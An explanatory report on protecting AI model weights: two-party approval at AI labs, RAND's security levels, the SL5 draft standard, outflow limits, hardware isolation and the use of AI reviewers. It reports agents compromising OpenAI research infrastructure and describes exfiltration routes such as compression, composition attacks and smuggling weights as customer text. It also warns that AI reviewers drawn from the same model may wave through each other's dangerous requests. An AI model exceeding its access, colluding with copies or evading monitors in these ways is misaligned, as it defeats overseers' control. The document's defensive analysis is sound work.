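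Trust between colleagues is harder to protect. After the Minnesota experiment, developers no longer assumed that a bad patch from the university was an honest mistake. Approvers who receive tests under a coworker's name may likewise become suspicious of that person's ordinary errors. The coworker should at least agree beforehand and be able to explain afterward. Invented employees avoid this problem, but approvers could spot them by checking the company directory, which would not expose a thief using a real employee's account.

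## How AI labs use multi-party approval to guard model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI say that employees need somebody else's approval before getting access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Google DeepMind has published how much protection it aims for but has said less about who approves what. Nearly all the public information comes from the companies themselves, and their promises about future models are easy to mistake for descriptions of what they do now.

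### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic has described its rule in the most detail. It called for two-party control in 2023, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that this control was in use by May 2025. The company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with the model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

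Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to protect strongly against most thieves, including criminal hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover governments that specifically target Anthropic, or "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover theft by anyone who can file a request in the approval system, although two-person rules exist mainly to stop a lone insider with legitimate access.

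A second approval presumably still makes theft harder for such an insider, but Anthropic claims only that it makes a thief who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As AiNews explains, the policy originally required Anthropic to add safeguards before releasing a model that crossed a certain capability threshold. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3, which separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Plans for stronger security now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, more as goals than as firm commitments. Anthropic made the change partly because one company might be unable to reach the higher levels by itself.

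Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and that it hires specialists to stage attacks on its systems. It also holds several security certifications. None of these shows how well its approvers judge requests. The 2025 report gives no refusal rate and no results from seeded test requests. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but doesn't say how many there were.

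### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher needs a model's weights to find out why the model gives strange answers to a certain question. In the process Anthropic describes, the researcher logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then authorize the request at the time it is made, so nobody can collect approvals weeks ahead as the Drift thieves did. Once approved, the researcher has access for a limited period before the system automatically withdraws it.

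A researcher's justification for accessing the weights might read "investigating odd answers in the newest model". The approver can check whether the researcher works on that model and whether the work needs the weights. But a thief could write the same justification as an honest researcher, and the approver can't check the commands the researcher will run after approval, because the researcher may not have written them yet.

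Anthropic has not specified who chooses the approver, whether the approver must come from another team, or how long a grant lasts. If an employee needs access for an afternoon but gets it for a week, a thief would have six extra days to use the account.

Anthropic collects security events in a central log, with automated alerts for suspicious activity, and says that its approval system makes access to weights easier to monitor. The most useful log would record who approved each session and also what the session read and sent out, which the approver does not see.

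A time limit alone does little to prevent copying. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes, well within an eight-hour grant. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a control it considers more specific to AI than two-party approval.

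At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 18.5 days, and only 36 gigabytes could leave in eight hours. An insider could still take the whole file over 56 such sessions, so the system has to track the total sent across sessions. A limit that low may also be impractical for a company that serves the public. If its models produced a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, sending the text would take 32 megabits per second. A thief who could send weights in place of that text could copy two terabytes in less than six days. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them.

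### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members from frontier AI companies, and defines five security levels according to which attackers a company could hold off.

| Security level | Attackers the system should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
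| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or don't target the company in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same state hackers |

The levels describe results, so a company can't reach one just by adding a second approver. If a thief can get in through a supplier, having two employees carefully review each other's requests won't keep the thief out.

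RAND also notes that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the full weights. A company can give staff an interface that lets them query the model or run particular analyses but makes copying the weights difficult. This may help more than requiring a second approval, because fewer people need to request the weights themselves.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that security at leading AI companies is roughly SL3. The estimate is not the result of an audit, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which does not cover the insiders best placed to take the weights. The commentary does find some SL4 measures at Anthropic. By February 2026, for example, the company allowed only approved programs to run on its devices. However, it enforced its limits on outgoing data through the network, while SL4 calls for enforcing them in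 hardware.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels as targets. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level for each dangerous capability, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. The framework does not specify how many people must approve access.

OpenAI has been more specific about approvals, saying in 2024 that access to research storage containing weights required approval from more than one party and lapsed unless somebody renewed it. This is close to Anthropic's design, and both accounts are the companies' own descriptions of their practices. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes the framework for leaving the details of those measures vague or missing.

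The commentary focuses mainly on models that companies use only internally. Researchers make versions with the safeguards removed, or train a model to behave badly so they can study it. Some of these may never go through the evaluations that trigger stronger security. A thief might prefer such a version to the public one, but an approval rule protects only the files on its list. The commentary therefore recommends that companies keep an inventory of every internal model and automatically identify which ones need closer review.

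METR, which evaluates AI models, offers companies a sample framework, so published frameworks may become more alike. The sample includes encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them inside the company, and protecting against insiders. A company that copies these measures into its own framework has committed to them, but readers still won't know whether it has implemented them.

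### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft adds requirements to the NIST catalogue of security controls, which already includes dual authorization.

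Under the draft, two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them, and at least one must be a weight custodian. Every job in the company has one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it has, and weight custodians have the highest.

| Sensitivity level | What the company asks of the employee |
| --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
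| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives an interview, has references interviewed, reports travel and accepts dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Also follows special rules for custodians, with intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

Two authorized people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and anyone who is not a custodian, such as a SenL-4 employee or a visiting technician, must be escorted by one throughout. These rules closely resemble the US Air Force's no-lone zones, but the draft omits the Air Force's requirement that each person be able to recognize a wrong act in the task. A custodian with perfect references could therefore approve a program without understanding it.

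Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and they present dual authorization partly as a way to compensate. It helps less than it might because both people go through the same vetting, and an agency that gets one agent through can probably get a second through.

The draft deals with shared weaknesses more directly in its rules for network equipment. It requires every connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It has no similar rule for the software approvers use to read requests, although a single altered page deceived all of Bybit's signers.

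The company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, would certify that a building meets the standard. The draft also lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A security chief whose company wants to start using a new data center has an incentive to certify it.

The draft is version 0.1 and is not binding. Its acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the team has been building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The RAND study he led had already warned that adequate security would need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

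### Approving code instead of a person

Today an approver usually decides whether to trust a colleague with access. Hardware isolation could change the question, because nobody would need to read the weights in unencrypted form. The version in the SL5 draft relies on the AI accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model, and works roughly as follows:

1. The chip proves what it is and which software it started with, by signing a report with a secret key built in at the factory. This is called attestation.
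2. Whoever controls the weights checks the report and sends them only to a genuine chip running approved software.
3. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted, so the computer that hosts the chip can't read them.
4. The chip shuts the host computer out of its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. Before the host regains access, the chip encrypts anything sensitive that has to leave.

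Even an administrator with full control of the host computer would see only encrypted data. The chip would also run only programs with a valid signature from the company. Approvers would then decide which programs to sign and under what conditions a chip may receive the weights.

Approvers who review programs instead of individual access requests would probably have fewer decisions to make. A company with 400 access requests a month might need to review only 20 new programs, and could spend days testing each one. But a bad program, once approved, can leak the weights every time it runs, whereas an approver who wrongly trusts a colleague exposes them for one session. DigiNotar had a similar problem when staff left their smart cards in the machines, because one approval then covered everything that followed.

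The decisions would also be harder, because approvers have to work out whether a program could leak the weights, and reviewing each part separately isn't enough. One approved operation might copy a block of numbers and another might send results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who runs them in the right order could export the model piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defenses. The chip can allow operations only in an approved sequence, or the company can merge many small operations into one larger program and check that as a whole.

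Either defense would make research slower. The draft bans interactive coding wherever software has direct access to protected weights, so a researcher who would try ten small changes in an afternoon has to get each one tested and signed. To keep work moving, the draft lets people and AI models run less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the internal network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Companies will be tempted to move the boundary between the two kinds of environment whenever a deadline is close.

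No commercial chip that the draft discusses does all of this yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The manufacturers' security claims do not cover physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design, removes the need to trust the main processor. Chip makers have to plan such features years before production, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

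Hardware isolation also moves some power to people who aren't on the list of approvers. If one administrator can add a program to the approved list, the effective quorum is one, however many people review the programs that go through the normal process. The chip's manufacturer also has some of this power because, under the draft, the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could install firmware that turned off the isolation, and no approver at the AI company would receive a request.

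### Leaks and access failures

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In early 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models. In both cases the company chose to give the weights to the recipients but had no technical means of stopping them from making more copies.

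Other failures have exposed information other than weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology. In March 2026, a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. An approval rule for weights would not have applied to any of these incidents. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build better models. According to the report, these are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and systems.

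*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an unauthorized group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company launched a limited release of the model. The commentary is a secondhand account and does not explain how the group obtained the contractor's access. It describes people using the model rather than stealing its weights. When someone can only use a model, the weights stay on the company's computers and the company can cut off the account.

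This is still serious when the company considers the model too dangerous for general release. Two-party control over the weights would not have prevented it, because the contractor didn't need the weights. The relevant approval was the one that let the contractor use the model, and it can fail in familiar ways. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of letting outside testers work with models whose weights are not public, both before and after release. The project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The seven risks it lists include stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended.

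Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outsiders only the access their task requires, for a limited time. An expiry date would close an account that a contractor had forgotten about, but it wouldn't stop a current contractor from sharing a login with friends. The AI company would see an approved account doing roughly what it was approved to do. Tying the login to a particular person's hardware key would help, as would an alert when one account is active in two places at once.

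## Which lessons carry over to copyable model weights

If a contractor copies model weights, the AI company can close the contractor's account but can't take back the copy. Approval rules were developed for assets that differ from weights. The table compares four kinds of asset on the properties these rules depend on.

| Property | Nuclear warhead | Bank money | Internet root key | Model weights |
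| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a theft leave something missing? | Yes | Usually, because an account is short | Only if the thief takes the module that holds the key | No |
| Can the owner undo the theft? | Only by finding the warhead | Often in part, by freezing or reversing payments | Yes, by replacing the key, though slowly | No |
| Who needs access on an ordinary day? | A few trained teams | Many staff, mostly for small sums | Nobody | Some staff, and every computer that runs the model |
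| Can two people watch the same act? | Yes | Partly, since both can see the invoice | Yes, from start to finish | Rarely, because a program carries it out |
| Can an approver tell a good request from a bad one? | Usually, since the steps are fixed | Often, by checking the paperwork | Yes, by comparing hashes | Often not |

The root key is the closest match to model weights, since it is also a digital secret that somebody could in principle copy unnoticed. It is valuable only because computers around the world accept its signatures, so a thief's copy becomes worthless once they trust a new key instead. But stolen weights don't depend on anyone's trust and will run on any suitable computers the thief can get.

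The root key is also easier to lock away than model weights. It is only needed for signing, so a hardware security module can use it without letting anyone read it. The chips that the SL5 draft describes would do something similar for weights, but they are not on sale yet.

### Where nuclear and banking practice breaks down

Two technicians beside a warhead can see the same cable and socket, and either can stop the other in time. But a researcher with access to weights may start a program that runs for eight hours and reads billions of numbers, and a colleague watching the whole time would see very little of what the program did. Watching would also be far too expensive. A large AI company may run thousands of programs a day that load the weights, and assigning an observer to each of just 1,000 of them for one shift would take 1,000 people.

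Nuclear custodians can also detect a loss by taking inventory. At Minot, a proper count would have come up six warheads short. An inventory of model weights would not reveal that someone had copied them, because every file would still be there.

Several bank controls don't carry over to model weights. Double-entry bookkeeping can't detect a copied file, because copying doesn't change any balance. Compulsory vacations don't help either, because a thief who has copied the weights has nothing left to cover up. Banks can also require more approvals for larger amounts, for example one signature below $10,000 and two above it. Access to plaintext (unencrypted) weights can't be graded this way, because it exposes the whole model whether the researcher has it for an hour or a month.

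Banks and exchanges can sometimes recover stolen money. Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about 45% of the stolen money, which was possible because other companies controlled places the money passed through. Stolen model weights can't be recovered this way because nobody has that kind of control over a copied file.

These differences make prevention more important, because a theft of weights is hard to detect and impossible to reverse. Banks can tolerate some careless approvers because the ledger reveals some of what they miss, but an AI company needs another way to catch what its approvers miss.

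### Limiting outflow in place of an inventory

A copy of the weights has to leave the building, and it is large. A company can therefore watch the exit instead of counting what remains. If a model has P parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each takes up b bits, and the connection carries r bits per second, the time to copy it is:

t = P · b / r

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. Transferring them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

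Thieves may be able to compress the weights before uploading them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes theft easier, but still ranks strict upload limits among the most effective defenses. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Outflow limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if compressed to a quarter |
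| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The delay gives the company time to notice the theft. If its monitoring had an independent 5% chance of catching the theft on each day, a thief who needed 93 days would escape less than 1% of the time. One who needed 23 days would escape about 30% of the time, and one who needed two hours would almost always escape. But a delay doesn't help if nobody is looking, as in the six days before Sky Mavis noticed the theft from Ronin.

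A cap on total outgoing data gives a firmer guarantee than an approval rule. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. That is 1% of a 1-terabyte model. The cap holds even if a thief has bribed both approvers, stolen their keys or altered their screens, provided the thief can't change the cap.

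The main difficulty is that the company must send data out to serve its customers, and a thief could send weights in place of the customers' text. At the 32 megabits per second needed for a million tokens per second, sending 1 terabyte of weights would take about three days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text before it leaves, because text generally compresses much better than weights. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the company could lower its limit on outgoing data to 3.2 megabits per second without slowing its customers, and the same theft would take about 29 days.

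The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would write the text that customers see, and the stronger model would only answer the weaker model's questions, within a strict limit on bits. If each answer were 10 bits long and the stronger model gave 100 million answers a day, sending out 1 terabyte would take about 22 years. But customers might get worse results on hard tasks, since the weaker model does the writing.

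*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a rule similar to double-entry bookkeeping, in which every message leaving the server has to match an incoming request. A program that started sending data on its own would therefore stand out. A thief could get around this by opening a customer account and requesting the data, so the paper combines the rule with identity checks, traffic monitoring and a way to revoke access quickly.

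Anthropic says that building its own limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its detection of attacks. The company also uses honeypots, decoys that honest staff have no reason to touch. A decoy partly makes up for the lack of an inventory, because opening it raises an alarm even though nothing has disappeared.

Outflow limits have gaps that lowering the limit won't close. They don't cover a drive that somebody carries out of the building. They also do little to protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key would get out in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need nothing more. A model that takes 93 days to steal may no longer be the best one available, but if it could help somebody build a weapon at the start, it would still be able to afterward.

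The company will also need exceptions to the bandwidth limit. Moving 1 terabyte to a new data center would take three months at 1 megabit per second, so staff will raise the limit or use another route, and a patient thief can wait until they do. A second approver is valuable for these transfers because they are rare enough to check properly. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which would make these transfers the main way for weights to leave.

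### Practices worth keeping

Several practices don't depend on a theft leaving a gap, so they suit weights about as well as they suit money or missiles.

| Practice | A failure that shows why | Use for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent approvers | At Minot, everyone believed the missiles carried dummy warheads | Someone outside the requester's team confirms that the work needs the weights |
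| Credentials bound to one person | At Punjab National Bank, an employee allegedly used colleagues' passwords | Each approval needs the approver's own hardware key |
| A quorum to change the quorum | On Drift, two approvals could change the administrator immediately | New approvers, new exceptions and a higher outflow limit all need at least as many approvals as access does |
| Witnessed ceremonies for rare acts | DigiNotar's staff left keys active with nobody watching | Witnesses attend when staff move weights to a new site or create the keys that encrypt them |
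| Seeded test requests | Nurses independently checked only 1% of the doses that required a double-check | Some requests have a false justification, and approvers should refuse them |

Independence is probably the hardest of these to achieve. The people who understand a request for weights tend to be the requester's close colleagues, who want the same project to succeed. An outsider has less to lose by objecting but may not know whether the work needs the weights. One solution is to require approval from both a close colleague and an outsider.

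AI companies may soon have outsiders on site who could serve as approvers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what employees get. They will verify safety practices and report incidents, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Neither account describes them as approvers. If they took on that job, their position would resemble that of the volunteers at a root key ceremony. Giving them a veto over access would be safer than letting them access the weights, because each additional person who can request the weights could steal them.

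### When AI agents make the requests

AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person with some independence, now do much of the work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

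People can't review every step of work on this scale. Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions from that month. If one in 10,000 had needed a person's approval and each approval took five minutes, the company would have needed about 52 people reviewing full-time. Few of these decisions are likely to involve weights, but agents can add to the number that do.

An approver can agree to a whole task instead of each step, but tasks are getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Approving such a task in advance means accepting a long series of actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet.

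Agents also make self-approval easier, because an engineer could have one agent request the weights and another approve the request. Some of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, and agents can start other agents. Approval software should therefore treat a person and every agent working for that person as one requester.

An employee may also be honest while their agent is not acting as intended. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. So an approver who trusts the employee still has to ask whether the employee wrote the request, or even knows about it.

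### AI systems as reviewers

Anthropic already uses automated review for its agents. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before it happens and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, so people see about one transcript in every one to two million.

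Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, these figures don't show how many dangerous actions get through.

The case for automated reviewers is still good. They don't get tired, they can read every request in full, and they can't be coerced by threats to their families. Human review is also in short supply. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

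AI reviewers are also much easier to test than human reviewers. They can review thousands of seeded test requests in an afternoon, so even the 24,000 tests needed to check three reviewers together become practical. But the company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, and they cover only the kinds of bad request that somebody thought to include.

The main argument against using copies of a model as approvers is that their errors are correlated. If the same model writes a request and reviews it, whatever led it to ask for something dangerous may also lead it to approve the request. At a correlation of 0.5, which matches THERP's high dependence, a reviewer that misses 5% of bad requests on its own would miss about half of those the requester had failed to recognize as bad. Adding ten more copies might hardly help, since wording that deceives one copy will often deceive the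 others. An attacker with access to the same model, or one like it, could also practice on it in private, which is much harder with a human approver. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

A model from another developer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, but the company might have to show its confidential requests to a competitor's system. Using one of the company's own older models would avoid that problem, though that model might be less capable and share some of the same training.

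The safest arrangement is to give the automated reviewer a veto on top of the human approvals already required. It can then block a request that two tired people would have approved, but it can't release the weights by itself if someone deceives it. The human approvers may become less careful because the software has already screened each request, so the company should plant requests that ought to be refused and measure how often people catch the ones the software misses.

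Companies can let software do more of the review when the work is less sensitive. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and small updates to changes that people had already approved. Routine changes are a sensible place to start, but small updates are riskier because an insider can get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part.

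### Whether approvals slow research more than they protect

Many researchers would object that nearly all requests for weights are honest, so a second approval mostly delays honest people. A thief can try to bypass the approval system, as the attackers at Binance did. The delays also affect safety researchers, who may need the weights to find out why a model misbehaves. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity, but thought companies could limit the effect.

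This objection is right that an approval nobody thinks about takes time and protects very little, and that a slow one encourages people to find a way around it. But a well-run rule can still be worth the money. Suppose a company gets 300 requests a week and each takes half an hour of staff time. That is 150 hours, or nearly four full-time employees, who might cost $2 million a year. If the rule lowered the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, it would be worth having whenever a theft would do more than $200 million of harm. Much of that harm could fall on people outside the company, so managers who count only the company's losses will undervalue the rule.

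Rapid progress is at least possible under such a rule. Anthropic's two-party control was in use by May 2025. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might have moved faster without the rule. Outsiders also can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

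The best response is to reduce the need for requests, for example with the restricted interfaces that RAND describes. Reviewers can then check the few remaining requests carefully without holding up the whole company. Building such interfaces takes engineers away from other work, and some research will always need the weights themselves.

OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence of how tighter controls affect a company's use of computing power. On August 7, 2026, it restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These controls limited where the model could run and were not approval rules. The figures suggest that a company can restrict one model and still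 use most of its computing power, but they don't show that the substitute research was equally useful. The company also has to check how well it protects the other models, because a thief can target those instead if they are nearly as capable and have weaker controls.
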